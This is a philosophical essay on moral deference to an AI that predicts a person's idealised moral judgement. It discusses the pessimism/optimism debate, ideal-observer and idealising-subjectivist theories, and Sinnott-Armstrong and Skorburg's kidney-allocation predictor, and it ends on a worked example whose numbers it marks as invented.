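# Deferring to an AI's prediction of your own idealised moral judgement

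## What it means to defer to a prediction of your own better judgement

Moral deference means holding a moral belief, or acting on a moral verdict, because it comes from another source rather than because one sees the reasons for it. People defer to parents, priests and friends, and since the early 2000s philosophers have argued over whether an adult should. An AI system could learn from a person's own moral judgements, estimate what she would conclude if she knew more, reasoned more clearly and were less biased, and report the result. If she acts on the report without seeing why it is right, she defers, although the judgement is in some sense her own.

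Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, retell the story of a kidney transplant surgeon whose phone woke him at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the chance of a successful transplant was falling. He was groggy, he had no time to read charts, and (they presume) he liked some of his patients more than others. They then imagine a surgeon in the same position who thinks patient A should have the kidney, but who also has an AI that has learned from her judgements in hundreds of conflicts between patients. The AI predicts what she would say if she were not ignorant, confused or biased. She has reason to be more confident if it agrees with her, and reason to stop and reflect if it disagrees, and to ask a hospital ethics committee if there is time.

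The surgeon in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's example does not defer to the AI, because "The doctor still has to decide." But a committee is hard to convene at 3 a.m. and the kidney will not keep, so it is easy to imagine a surgeon who does defer. Suppose the AI predicts that she would choose patient B, and she gives B the kidney even though she cannot see why B should come first. That would be moral deference, which Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not recommend.

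The second case, which involves no emergency, adapts an example from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) by the philosopher Alison Hills. In the original, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral issues. Without thinking further about them, she talks to a friend she knows to be normally trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. In the adapted version, an AI replaces the friend. It tells Eleanor, without giving reasons, that a better-informed, clearer-thinking and less biased version of herself would judge eating meat to be wrong. Eleanor knows that the system is usually accurate about her, so she accepts the verdict and gives up meat.

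### Testimony, deference and the idealised self

Eleanor's original friend gives her moral testimony, which is a statement that an act is right, wrong, good or bad, offered to another person to believe. Whether Eleanor defers depends on what sustains her belief afterwards. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, defines deference as forming and sustaining a belief on the basis of some other act of believing the same thing. If the friend had described how farm animals live, and Eleanor had come to see for herself why that matters, the friend's word would have prompted her belief but not sustained it. Much ordinary advice works this way, and Howell does not count it as deference. Covaci's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Against Moral Deference*, uses a wider definition that covers acting on someone's word as well as believing it. This is useful in the surgeon's case,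 because she may act on the verdict for patient B without ever settling whether she believes it.

Much deference on moral topics is deference about non-moral facts. As Hills (2013) observes in *Moral Testimony*, nobody disputes that Eleanor may normally trust her friend on whether animals can suffer, and the answer may well change her moral view. Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009) focuses on pure moral deference, in which a person who already has the relevant non-moral facts defers on the moral question itself. *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* gives the example of Melanie, who adopts her friend Maggie's view that eating meat is wrong although Maggie knows no relevant non-moral fact that Melanie lacks. Hills, by contrast, calls moral testimony "pure" when it comes without supporting reasons. Eleanor's exchange with the AI is pure in both senses if she has already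 read up on farming and animal minds. The surgeon's is not pure in McGrath's sense, because she has not opened the charts. Her ignorance is one of the things the AI is meant to correct for.

A person's idealised self is who she would be with specified improvements, such as full information, clear reasoning and freedom from bias. Her idealised judgement is what that self would conclude about what the actual person ought to do. Appeals to such judgements predate machine learning. In the 1970s, US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that most Americans lacked the information they needed to judge the death penalty, and that with better information they would find it "shocking, unjust, and unacceptable". Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take Marshall's hypothesis as a model for moving from what people do say to what they would say. A predictor is an AI system that does this for one person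 by estimating her idealised judgement and reporting it to her.

A predictor's report is not quite moral testimony, because it is about Eleanor, whereas the friend's statement is about eating meat. The report is that she would judge eating meat to be wrong under improved conditions, and she could accept this and still ask whether eating meat is wrong. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, draws a similar distinction using everyday advice. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether they may ask Tom's parents, who are richer than Sara's, for the larger contribution. If a friend warns them that Tom's parents would be upset, the couple have psychological information and must still make the moral judgement themselves. If they already know that the parents would pay gladly but still want to know whether asking is reasonable, they want a moral judgement from their friend.

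Eleanor wants a moral judgement too, but she gets a psychological claim. To use it as an answer, she needs a premise linking "my idealised self would judge that I ought to do this" to "I ought to do this". Without that premise, she has learned something about herself but can't draw any conclusion about the ethics of eating meat. This difficulty does not arise in the same form with a human adviser, because the friend asserts the moral claim directly and takes responsibility for it.

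### Google Maps and Google Morals

Howell begins his paper with Google Maps. He does not know New York well, so he relies on the app to find restaurants, and he sees nothing unreasonable in that. He then imagines that Google releases a second app, Google Morals, which instantly answers moral questions that users type in, such as whether the pleasure of eating a steak outweighs the animal's suffering, or whether to push a man onto the trolley tracks to save five others. Relying on this app seems to Howell like a bad idea, and he reports that many others share the reaction.

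To exclude the easy explanations, he grants that moral judgements can be objectively true and that some people know a wide range of moral truths. He also argues that the unease would remain even if everyone knew the app to be reliable. If he is right, the unease cannot just be a suspicion that the app gives wrong answers.

Howell goes on to defend the asymmetry claim, which is more modest than the reaction might suggest. According to this claim, moral deference has a flaw that non-moral deference generally lacks, and this makes moral deference worse, other things being equal. The claim allows that some non-moral deference is bad and that people sometimes should defer on moral questions. Young children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all, and a sociopath often should. Normal adults should defer when the situation is urgent and inaction would have dire consequences, as on the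 surgeon's night. Howell even allows that the drawback of deferring might almost always matter less than the risk of acting impermissibly, but he holds that it would still have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring.

Other writers in the debate have settled on claims of about this strength. The critical position is usually called pessimism, and its rejection optimism. Crisp (2014), in *Moral testimony pessimism*, takes pessimism to hold that trusting other people's word on moral questions is in some way "morally or epistemically regrettable". He reads this as a pro tanto claim, meaning that other considerations can outweigh the regrettable feature. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, holds that letting someone else do one's moral reasoning needs a justification in each case, whereas letting them do one's non-moral reasoning does not. A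 diner may let a companion calculate the tip purely for convenience, but convenience would be a poor excuse for Eleanor to defer on a moral question.

The evidence for all this is mostly reactions to examples, and Sliwa thinks the examples are bad. In an extreme case she offers, Sam stands by a lake where a child is drowning, worries about his expensive new suit, and phones a friend to ask whether he should go in. The case is disturbing because of Sam's moral ignorance, and phoning his friend is the best thing he does. Sliwa traces other troubling cases to ulterior motives, or to the fact that the question is controversial (relying on one person's word about a controversial matter is risky in any field). Without those features, she argues, the cases are ordinary moral advice, which people have good reasons to seek, because they suspect their own bias or know someone who is better at noticing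 unfairness. She is arguing against the principle that a mature person always goes wrong in relying on moral testimony, even from a source she knows to be reliable. Fileva replies that arguments of this sort defeat only that strong principle and not the presumption.

Neither the surgeon's case nor Eleanor's settles the matter. The surgeon's case avoids the fault in Sam's, because nobody would think less of her for being unsure between two patients. But she is short of facts and time, and either shortage would largely excuse deference. Eleanor has the facts and as much time as she likes, but her question is controversial, and Sliwa can say that the controversy causes the discomfort. The intuition behind the asymmetry claim therefore deserves some weight, though less than its frequent repetition in the literature might suggest.

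Howell argues that the asymmetry between moral and non-moral deference remains even when the source is oneself. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably trust that belief. But it would be odd for a man with "moral amnesia", who cannot recall his old values, to readopt the belief that abortion is wrong only because he discovers he once held it. Howell concludes that the trouble with moral deference cannot lie in worries about the adviser's honesty, since hardly anyone suspects his past self of manipulating him.

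A predictor complicates the lesson in two ways. The amnesiac's earlier self actually held the belief, but nobody has made the idealised judgement and perhaps nobody ever will, so Howell's "other act of believing" becomes hypothetical. Eleanor must also rely on a machine, and on the people who built it, to learn what her idealised self would judge. This brings back the questions about accuracy and honesty that self-deference seemed to remove.

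### Two ways to be a pessimist

Pessimists disagree about what is wrong with relying on moral testimony. In a 2007 paper, Robert Hopkins separates two kinds of explanation. On an Unavailability view, moral testimony never makes moral knowledge available to its recipient. On an Unusability view, it can, but some further norm makes it illegitimate to use that knowledge. Hopkins rejects five versions of the Unavailability view and argues that any other version would fail too. For the Unusability view, he proposes a norm that requires people to grasp for themselves the moral reasons behind a moral view. He presents this as the most plausible form of pessimism but leaves open whether pessimism is true.

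The second view can sound paradoxical, but an example from Fileva helps explain it. A journal asks a scholar to review a manuscript, and she learns that the other reviewer is better placed to judge it than she is. Copying his verdict might well give her a more accurate opinion, but it would still be inappropriate because the journal asked for her own.

Hills arrives at much the same division by setting out a puzzle about moral testimony. There seems to be moral knowledge, testimony seems able to pass it on, and gaining knowledge always seems acceptable, so it is unclear how accepting moral testimony could be wrong. On Unavailability views, testimony does not pass the knowledge on, while on Unusability views, gaining it in this way is not always acceptable. Hills thinks that doubts about the reliability of moral advisers partly explain people's suspicion, but that they cannot explain the thought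 "it is important that I think about this matter myself", since the same doubts apply to one's own judgement. That seems right, and it favours the Unusability view as an account of what worries pessimists, though it does not show that the worry is a good one.

Prominent pessimists about moral deference include Hills, Howell, Crisp, McGrath, Julia Driver and Philip Nickel. Between them, they have objected that it involves lost autonomy, missing understanding and damage to virtue. The best-known optimists are Sliwa, Linda Zagzebski and David Enoch. In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, McGrath (2026) defends her view that pure deference leaves a person unable to do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. She responds to Sliwa and to a 2025 argument by Williamson that unease about deference is merely a parochial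 preference for autonomy. The debate has recently extended to machines, and some of her test cases involve artificial moral advisers.

### From a standard to an act

Hopkins's distinction matters for predictors because several steps come before anyone defers. In the surgeon's case, someone must first choose a standard of idealisation, which defines what counts as an improvement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg choose the removal of ignorance, confusion and bias. Another designer might also want the idealised surgeon to have met every patient's family, and that surgeon might choose differently. The system then uses the actual surgeon's past choices to predict what the idealised surgeon would conclude. It reports a name, either alone, with a probability, or with the features of the two patients that produced the result. The surgeon may treat this report as a second opinion, as a reason to reopen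 the question, or as the answer. The last step is the act itself, giving patient B the kidney.

These steps can fail separately. A system might predict with perfect accuracy what the surgeon would say under a badly chosen standard. It might predict well under a good standard but report a near tie as a plain "B". Or the surgeon might read far more certainty into a careful report than its figures support. Someone who doubts that Eleanor can gain moral knowledge from a predictor will look for a defect in the standard, the prediction or the report, and better engineering or philosophy might fix some of the defects they find. Someone who holds an Unusability view can grant that all three are sound. They object to the uptake, because Eleanor let the report settle the question even though she had the facts and a free afternoon.

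## Why an idealised self's verdict might have authority

The case for deferring to a predictor depends on whether there is good reason to accept the linking premise: if my idealised self would judge that I ought to do something, then I ought to do it.

Several philosophical theories explain moral truth, reasons for action or a person's own good by the responses of someone improved in certain ways. They differ on who that person is and what question she answers.

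### Firth's ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth set out an especially demanding version in 1952. In his view, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. This observer knows every non-moral fact, which in Eleanor's case would include what happens on each farm and what the animals feel. (Firth leaves out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong.) The observer is also "omnipercipient", meaning that she pictures all the facts vividly and at once, whereas most people know them only in the abstract. She is disinterested, so she has no personal stake, and dispassionate, so she has no special feeling for any of the people involved. Her reactions are consistent across cases, and she is otherwise a normal human being.

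Liking a patient could not bias an observer like this, so Firth's list covers the faults that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want an AI to correct in a surgeon. But the observer is neither the surgeon nor Eleanor, and nothing in the description refers to Eleanor's own values. If Firth is right, Eleanor's idealised judgement matters only so far as the improvements would make her resemble the ideal observer, and the judgement of a stranger with the same improvements would do equally well. A personal predictor would then have no advantage over an impersonal one, except perhaps more data about its subject.

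Critics object that nobody can work out how an omniscient being would respond. A predictor may not help, since it learns only from the judgements of people who knew far less than such a being would.

### Advice from a better-informed self

In the 1980s, Peter Railton explained a person's good as what she would want her actual self to want if she had full information about herself and her situation. He wanted an account that she would not find "intolerably alienating". *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) defends the idea with an example about ice cream. If someone would like butter pecan on trying it, then it suits her, even though she does not want it now. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes.

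Railton's account concerns what is good for a person, but eating meat might be good for Eleanor and still be wrong. Sobel traces such accounts to John Stuart Mill, whose test is which of two options an informed person prefers with moral considerations set aside. A predictor that applied this test at 3 a.m. would identify the choice that was best for the surgeon. To get a moral verdict, we have to ask the informed self the moral question, and we then need an argument that information improves moral judgement as well as judgement about one's own interests.

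In *Internal Reasons*, Michael Smith (1995) applies the idea to reasons for action in general. He holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what she would desire if she were fully rational, and distinguishes two ways of understanding this. On the example model, she has reason to do whatever her fully rational self would do in her place. On the advice model, she has reason to do what that self would want her to do, given how she actually is.

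Smith's illustration, adapted from Gary Watson, is a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash her opponent in the face with her racquet. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, applies both models to the case. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake her opponent's hand, so on the example model the actual player has a reason to walk over. But if she does, she will not be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent. On the advice model, the rational version takes the player's anger into account and wants her to leave the court and calm down. This is the better answer. Overton (1996), reviewing Smith's paper, says it is better to ask the calmer self "what he would do if he were me".

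The example model has a more general problem, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy. People have some reasons only because they fall short of the ideal. Eleanor has a reason to read about farming because she is ignorant of it, and a fully informed Eleanor would lack that reason.

A predictor could easily mix up the two models. Suppose patient B's operation is much harder than patient A's, and the surgeon could manage it if she were rested. A system that predicts what a clear-headed surgeon would do might name B, but a clear-headed adviser who knew how groggy the actual surgeon was might name A or tell her to wake a colleague. An idealised judgement here means the adviser's conclusion, because it concerns what the actual person ought to do. A system trained only on the surgeon's past choices will not reliably capture this difference unless someone designs it to.

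Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, argues that the example model can accommodate Smith's criticisms. He adds that Smith's own model, so far as it connects reasons to advice, no longer meets the requirement both models were supposed to capture, that reasons connect with a person's motivation. The worry is understandable, since a person can receive excellent advice and feel no motivation to follow it.

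Tubert replies that the adviser must hold fixed what the person is capable of doing and those of her desires that do not rest on other desires. If someone wants to take the number 5 bus because she thinks it goes to the beach, she will lose that desire on learning that it goes elsewhere, so the adviser can disregard it. But if she simply woke up longing for the beach, the adviser must take that longing as given. In Eleanor's case, the adviser would take her liking for the taste of meat as given, but could disregard a wish to eat meat for its iron if other food supplied enough. Such advice has a good chance of moving her because it starts from what she already cares about. However, the adviser would also have to take as given a cruel desire that rests on no other desire, so Tubert's formula does not guarantee that the advice is moral.

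Smith's way of closing this gap relies on a bold assumption that good reasoning would bring everyone to the same desires, whatever they wanted at the start. Overton explains that Smith thinks ordinary talk about reasons presupposes this. People would converge by making their desires more coherent, adding general desires that justify the specific ones and dropping those that do not fit. Hallvard Lillehammer notes that, on Smith's view, there are no moral reasons at all without this convergence. Overton doubts that it would happen. Many sets of desires might be equally coherent, and he sees no reason why the process would have to change all of a person's arbitrary desires.

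Overton's doubt seems justified, because it is hard to see why consistent reasoning alone should bring a contented meat-eater and a committed vegan to the same view. The doubt also affects anyone who uses Smith's theory to defend a predictor. On that theory, Eleanor's verdict would carry moral authority only if everyone else's fully rational self agreed with it. If accurate predictions for many people showed lasting disagreement, they would be evidence against the theory that gave them their authority.

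### Two readings of the linking premise

The linking premise could be true for two different reasons. On the constitutive reading, the idealised judgement makes the moral claim true, so eating meat is wrong for Eleanor because her idealised self would judge it wrong. On the evidential reading, whether eating meat is wrong doesn't depend on what anyone would judge, but the idealised judgement is good evidence because her idealised self is well placed to tell.

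An election forecast resembles the constitutive case. The count settles who wins, so a pollster who correctly predicts the count has also predicted the winner. Predicting the diagnosis of a panel of doctors is more like the evidential case, because the doctors could be wrong about the disease even if the prediction of their diagnosis is perfect.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, calls the constitutive view idealizing subjectivism. He defines it as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain favourable attitudes towards it after some idealisation. The words "and because" are essential, since someone who believes in independent moral truths could accept the rest of the formula by holding that fully informed people would recognise those truths among the other facts. Firth, Railton and Smith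 each use ideal responses to explain what moral claims, a person's good or reasons consist in, so their theories support the constitutive reading. The evidential reading needs only the weaker assumption that people judge moral questions more reliably when they know more, think more clearly and have fewer biases.

Eleanor's position depends on which reading is correct. On the constitutive reading, an accurate predictor gives her the fact that settles her question. She doesn't need to ask whether her idealised self is a good judge of ethics, just as nobody asks whether the voters were right about who won an election. The prediction has to be about her own idealised self, because another person's would settle what is right for that person (unless everyone's idealised judgements converge). She relies on the machine for a fact about her own psychology, although an unusually complicated one.

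On the evidential reading, Eleanor treats the machine's prediction as evidence of what her idealised self would judge, and that judgement as evidence of what is right. A perfectly accurate predictor could still mislead her, because her idealised self might be wrong. This reading also gives her no special reason to consult her own idealised self. If she grew up in a family that treated animals as objects, and some of that attitude would survive the idealisation, she might do better with a prediction of somebody else's judgement.

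On the constitutive reading, someone with such an upbringing makes no mistake in acting on his contempt for animals if it survives every improvement. Carlsmith accepts that his view has implications like this, and concedes that someone with perfectly coherent values could aim to maximise suffering without being in error relative to those values. Many people will find these implications harder to accept in ethics than in matters of taste.

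A further difficulty arises because the predictor reports a judgement. Carlsmith considers the simple view that what is good is whatever a person would believe to be good if she had full information. Suppose she has that information and wonders whether pleasure is good. On this view, the answer depends on whether she believes it is, which is what she is trying to decide. Eleanor's idealised self would face the same problem about meat if she accepted the constitutive reading. She could escape it by simply making up her mind, but the theory gives her no basis for the decision. Carlsmith suggests that a constitutive theory does better with attitudes that arise less deliberately, such as desires. A predictor built on such a theory would estimate what Eleanor's idealised self would *want* her to do, and Eleanor would have to accept that as an answer to a question about right and wrong.

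### Why correct a judgement that makes itself true?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch also challenges the constitutive reading. Someone who uses a watch to learn the time has a good reason to check the battery, because the time does not depend on the watch and a fresh battery makes the watch more reliable. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and this reason would disappear. Enoch thinks the same holds for attitudes. If Eleanor's attitudes make eating meat right or wrong, it is unclear why her current attitudes should not count.

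The obvious reply is that idealised attitudes give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument but thinks a theory needs some rationale besides matching the answers people already wanted. David Lewis suggested another reply, that idealisation reflects ordinary practice, since people often try to imagine an option more fully before they decide whether it is good. Enoch thinks they do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, in independent values that fuller imagination will help them detect. He makes an exception for philosophers who propose to revise ordinary thinking about value and keep only what they can vindicate. Sobel points out that this exception is large, because many of the best-known defenders of idealisation had this aim.

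Sobel also offers a rationale that he thinks Enoch overlooked. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, a tester might have her cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, so that the taste of toothpaste does not spoil whichever comes first. The tester needs no view about which flavour she ought to prefer. The precautions give her an accurate idea of what each flavour is like, and her own preference decides the matter. Idealisation likewise tracks independent facts, but these are non-moral facts about what each option would be like. A desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option. So someone who thinks that desires ground a person's good has a reason, within that view, to look to informed desires. Enoch answered Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

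Sobel's rationale convincingly explains why a predictor should correct ignorance, such as Eleanor's mistakes about farming, but it does much less to explain why a predictor should remove bias. Suppose the surgeon knows everything relevant about her patients and still prefers A because she likes him. Her preference rests on an accurate picture of both options, so Sobel's rationale gives no ground for overruling it. Carlsmith asks, more generally, what could count as an evaluative bias if there is no independent evaluative truth. A defender of the constitutive reading can reply that the surgeon may well disown her favouritism. But then the correction gets its authority from her present wish to be fair, and it would have no authority for a surgeon without that wish.

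On the evidential reading, correcting for bias is easy to justify. Liking a patient has no bearing on his claim to a kidney, so a judge without such feelings is more likely to get the answer right. Sobel limits his defence to theories of well-being, where favouritism between people hardly arises. For a moral predictor that removes bias as well as ignorance, the evidential reading is the easier one to defend.

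### Whether one self could know enough, and whether to listen to her

Sobel's rationale also requires the idealised person to have what Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast" of each option, including how it would feel. Sobel had argued in 1994 that this might be impossible, and David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb raised similar doubts in the same period. One of Sobel's examples is the first kiss. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone, and after the first few she no longer could. Erasing her memory each time would solve that problem, but she would then be unable to compare the kisses.

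Eleanor's question raises a version of this problem. Her idealised self might need to know first-hand what it is like to grow up vegetarian and find meat repellent, and what it is like to grow up on a farm and eat meat happily. Nobody can have both childhoods, and vivid knowledge of either would probably affect her impression of the other.

This is a serious objection to a theory that ranks every life a person might lead. It matters less for the surgeon, who needs to know about test results, waiting times and the chance that each transplant will succeed, all of which one person can hold in mind. Eleanor's case lies somewhere between. There are also less demanding standards. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, and Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. A real person might come close to meeting these standards, at least on a narrow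 question, but the verdict would be less final because further information might overturn it.

Rosati's objection also concerns authority. Even if a fully informed self were possible, she might have changed so much that the actual person had no reason to heed her. Carlsmith illustrates this problem by imagining an idealised version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which are computing something that he cannot explain to the actual Joe. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith cannot tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has gone wrong. The example casts some doubt on Firth's description of an omniscient observer who is "otherwise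 normal", because knowing everything would leave little of a normal person intact.

Sobel is less troubled by the gap between actual and idealised selves. A visitor who asks local people for a good restaurant does not feel threatened by the preferences she would form if she knew the town as they do, and Sobel thinks that people are not usually alienated from their better-informed desires. This is true of restaurants, where the change is small and the visitor will soon taste the result. It is much less clear for galaxy Joe. Rosati's own remedy, in a 1996 paper, is to count only those idealised desires that a person would have under conditions she herself finds authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. (The worry that obeying an altered self threatens one's autonomy is a separate objection.)

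Carlsmith says he puts more trust in a less idealised version of himself. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that is not much cleverer than he is but can travel anywhere and see what his actions really do to people. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. If he is right to trust the ghost more, further idealisation does not always bring more authority. Eleanor might have more reason to listen to a predictor that corrected a few of her errors than to one that simulated an omniscient Eleanor, even if the simulation worked perfectly.

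### Which idealisation?

Carlsmith's main argument is that a person can be idealised in many ways, that these may lead to different verdicts, and that nothing marks one of them out as correct. He contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose programmers have written its only goal, making paperclips, into a particular part of its code. One could improve the robot's knowledge and reasoning while keeping that goal fixed. But human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods, and they conflict, so anyone idealising a person has to decide which values to keep.

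Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Her idealised self would be an egoist who thinks the book opened her eyes if the idealisation includes reading it, and otherwise an altruist who thinks the book is a kind of brainwashing. The values a person ends up with might also depend on the order in which they read certain authors or have certain experiences.

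Full information, the most natural candidate for a neutral standard, does not resolve every conflict. Carlsmith imagines a man who thinks that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy a suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs, but no fact about suits or children settles which. A procedure that favours simple principles may give a different answer from one that stays close to his intuitions.

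Perhaps the person's own preferences could determine the procedure. Eleanor's idealised self would then be the person she now wants to become. But she may be torn about that too, and it is not clear why her preferences about procedures should outrank her other preferences. She could also choose badly. Some people, for example, would choose a procedure that locked in their present beliefs and never exposed them to contrary evidence.

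We cannot rule out an idealisation procedure by saying that people would not choose it if they were more idealised. That argument is circular, because we must already know which idealisation to use. It is also not enough that the person who emerges from a procedure would approve of it, since, as Carlsmith observes, successful brainwashing could pass that test.

Carlsmith considers two replies on behalf of the constitutive view. The first is that different procedures might eventually converge, at least if one excludes the obviously bad ones. The second is that one might tolerate some vagueness, as people do with most concepts. This reply has some force, because a verdict may hold across nearly all plausible procedures even if no single procedure is privileged. Carlsmith is confident that none of his plausible idealised selves would devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, which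 gives him a good reason not to. But one can't assume that procedures would also agree on a difficult question like Eleanor's without checking.

Carlsmith concludes that idealised selves are "candidate advisors" and that the actual person must choose how far to follow them, which leaves room for deference. In the discussion below the essay, a reader proposes idealising in small steps, each of which endorses the next, and Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to the result over one's present self. His argument damages the claim that one idealised self defines what is valuable, but it does far less damage to the evidential reading, since a patient can learn from several good doctors without first proving that one of them is ideal.

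### When two procedures disagree about Eleanor

Suppose that in one procedure Eleanor learns all the facts about farming, then reflects calmly for a long time and makes her principles consistent. She concludes that it is permissible to eat animals that have lived well. In another procedure she learns the same facts but spends several months on farms and in slaughterhouses before she reflects, and she concludes that eating meat is wrong. Both versions of Eleanor are informed and clear-headed, and neither procedure looks like brainwashing. Someone who prefers the first may say that the slaughterhouse upset her and distorted her judgement, and someone who prefers the second may reply that detachment is itself a bias.

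On the evidential reading, two well-placed judges disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Their disagreement does not change the answer, but it leaves Eleanor with weaker evidence than either verdict alone would have given her. On the constitutive reading, there is no fact beyond their verdicts for the judges to be right or wrong about. One could say that eating meat is wrong relative to one procedure and permissible relative to the other, or that it is indeterminate whether Eleanor ought to stop.

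On either reading, "your idealised judgement" does not refer to a single judgement, just as a divided family has no single opinion. More data about Eleanor would improve the prediction for each procedure, but the verdicts would differ as much as before. A report that her idealised self is "70 per cent likely" to judge eating meat wrong would therefore be ambiguous. It might mean that the system is unsure what she would conclude under one specified procedure, and a better system could reduce that uncertainty. Or it might mean that seven in ten reasonable procedures would lead her to that conclusion, in which case even a perfect predictor would report 70 per cent.

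## How an AI could predict what you would conclude

Once a designer has chosen a standard of idealisation, a predictor has to estimate how a person actually makes moral judgements and how those judgements would change if the person met the standard. Researchers can check the first estimate by asking the person, but the second is much harder to check because nobody ever sees an idealised person decide.

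### Artificial Improved Democracy

The surgeon's AI comes from a proposal that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call Artificial Improved Democracy. It starts from surveys of the public, corrects the results for common errors, and runs on a computer. They first rejected two simpler methods. They decided against programming a machine to apply moral principles to each case because moral theorists disagree about which principles are right. They also decided against having a deep-learning system find its own patterns in many thousands of moral judgements. That would take an enormous amount of data, because any word in a description might matter, and the system could predict a verdict without revealing anything that people would recognise as a reason for it. In their hybrid method, people tell the machine which features of a case may matter, and the machine learns how much each feature matters to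 a particular person.

The researchers first ask members of the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features of patients should influence who gets a kidney, and which should not. The answers to the second question list the influences that people themselves regard as biases. The researchers then merge duplicates, clarify vague descriptions and add features that ethicists have proposed but that people might forget in a quick survey. This editing can bring in the researchers' own assumptions, so they show the edited list to new participants and ask what to add or remove. In preliminary surveys, almost everyone wanted urgency, waiting time and the likelihood of success to count, and the vast majority wanted to exclude race, gender, religion and wealth. People disagreed about dependants, mental health and criminal records.

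A list of relevant features does not settle who gets the kidney when some features favour one patient and some favour the other. People also seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should matter. The researchers therefore ask participants to choose between two patients in such conflicts. *AI Methods in Bioethics* (Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, 2020) gives an example in which patient A is 34, has two dependants and used to have three alcoholic drinks a day, while patient B is 46, has one dependant and has no history of drinking. The number of possible comparisons grows exponentially with the number of features, so participants see only a selection. On the project's website they can also choose to flip a coin, which shows the researchers which differences a participant considers too small to matter.

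Finally, the researchers use machine learning to fit a model to each participant's choices, training it on some, testing it on others and refining it. Because the model uses features that people recognise as reasons, it can often show why a participant favours one patient over another. It may need to be fairly complicated, since the weight of one moral consideration can depend on others. For example, having several children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

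The surgeon's model therefore combines other people's list of features with her own weights. If she cares about something that nobody put on the list, the model cannot take it into account.

### Correcting the model

So far, the model predicts the surgeon's actual judgements, including the bad ones. To correct it, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg rely on what they call the Marshall hypothesis, after Justice Marshall's claim that better-informed Americans would reject the death penalty. The claim is about what people would believe if they knew certain facts, so researchers can test it by giving people those facts. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that a 1976 study by Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar confirmed the claim. They propose to estimate the effects of other errors in a similar way.

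To detect ignorance, they would give participants different amounts of information and see how their answers change. If the surgeon chooses differently once she knows more, and she agrees that the new information is relevant, her earlier choice depended on her ignorance. To detect confusion, they would vary the complexity of the cases by describing each patient with three, six or nine features. A surgeon who gives great weight to drinking only when she has nine features to consider may have lost track of the others. But the other features may also give her a good reason to care more about drinking, and they admit that it may be hard to tell these explanations apart.

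To reduce bias, the researchers would hide features such as race from participants. A postal code can still reveal a good deal about race and wealth, so they would also check whether the model favours white patients over black patients who are otherwise alike. This check requires the system to hold data on race. Skorburg and colleagues add that if people say race should not count but it influences their choices, the researchers can remove race from the model.

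Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe these as rough suggestions, and they have not tested all of them. One difficulty is that Marshall's hypothesis is about a population. Suppose that information about farming turned 30 out of every 100 meat-eaters against eating meat. We would learn a lot about meat-eaters in general, but not whether Eleanor was one of the 30. Researchers cannot both inform her and leave her uninformed, so they would have to guess from people who resemble her. The surgeon is an easier subject because she can judge hundreds of similar cases, some with full charts and some without. Eleanor has one question and no comparable answers from which a machine could learn how she weighs different considerations.

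Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also adopt the evidential reading of the AI's output and leave the decision to the doctor, at least for the foreseeable future. But they compare the AI to GPS, which they say drivers should often trust even against their instincts. This comparison fits awkwardly with leaving the decision to the doctor, since a driver who turns left only because of the GPS is deferring to it.

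### A kidney example with invented numbers

A small example shows how much depends on the correction. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a system has studied the surgeon's past choices and found that this formula describes them well:

Score for A over B = 0.08 × (A's extra years of life) + 0.3 × (A's extra dependants) + 0.5 (if she likes A)

A positive score favours patient A and a negative score favours patient B. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts the score into the probability that she chooses A, so a score of zero gives 50 per cent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted formula of this kind to study choices about who should receive a kidney, although its patients are hypothetical and its formula has no term for liking them.

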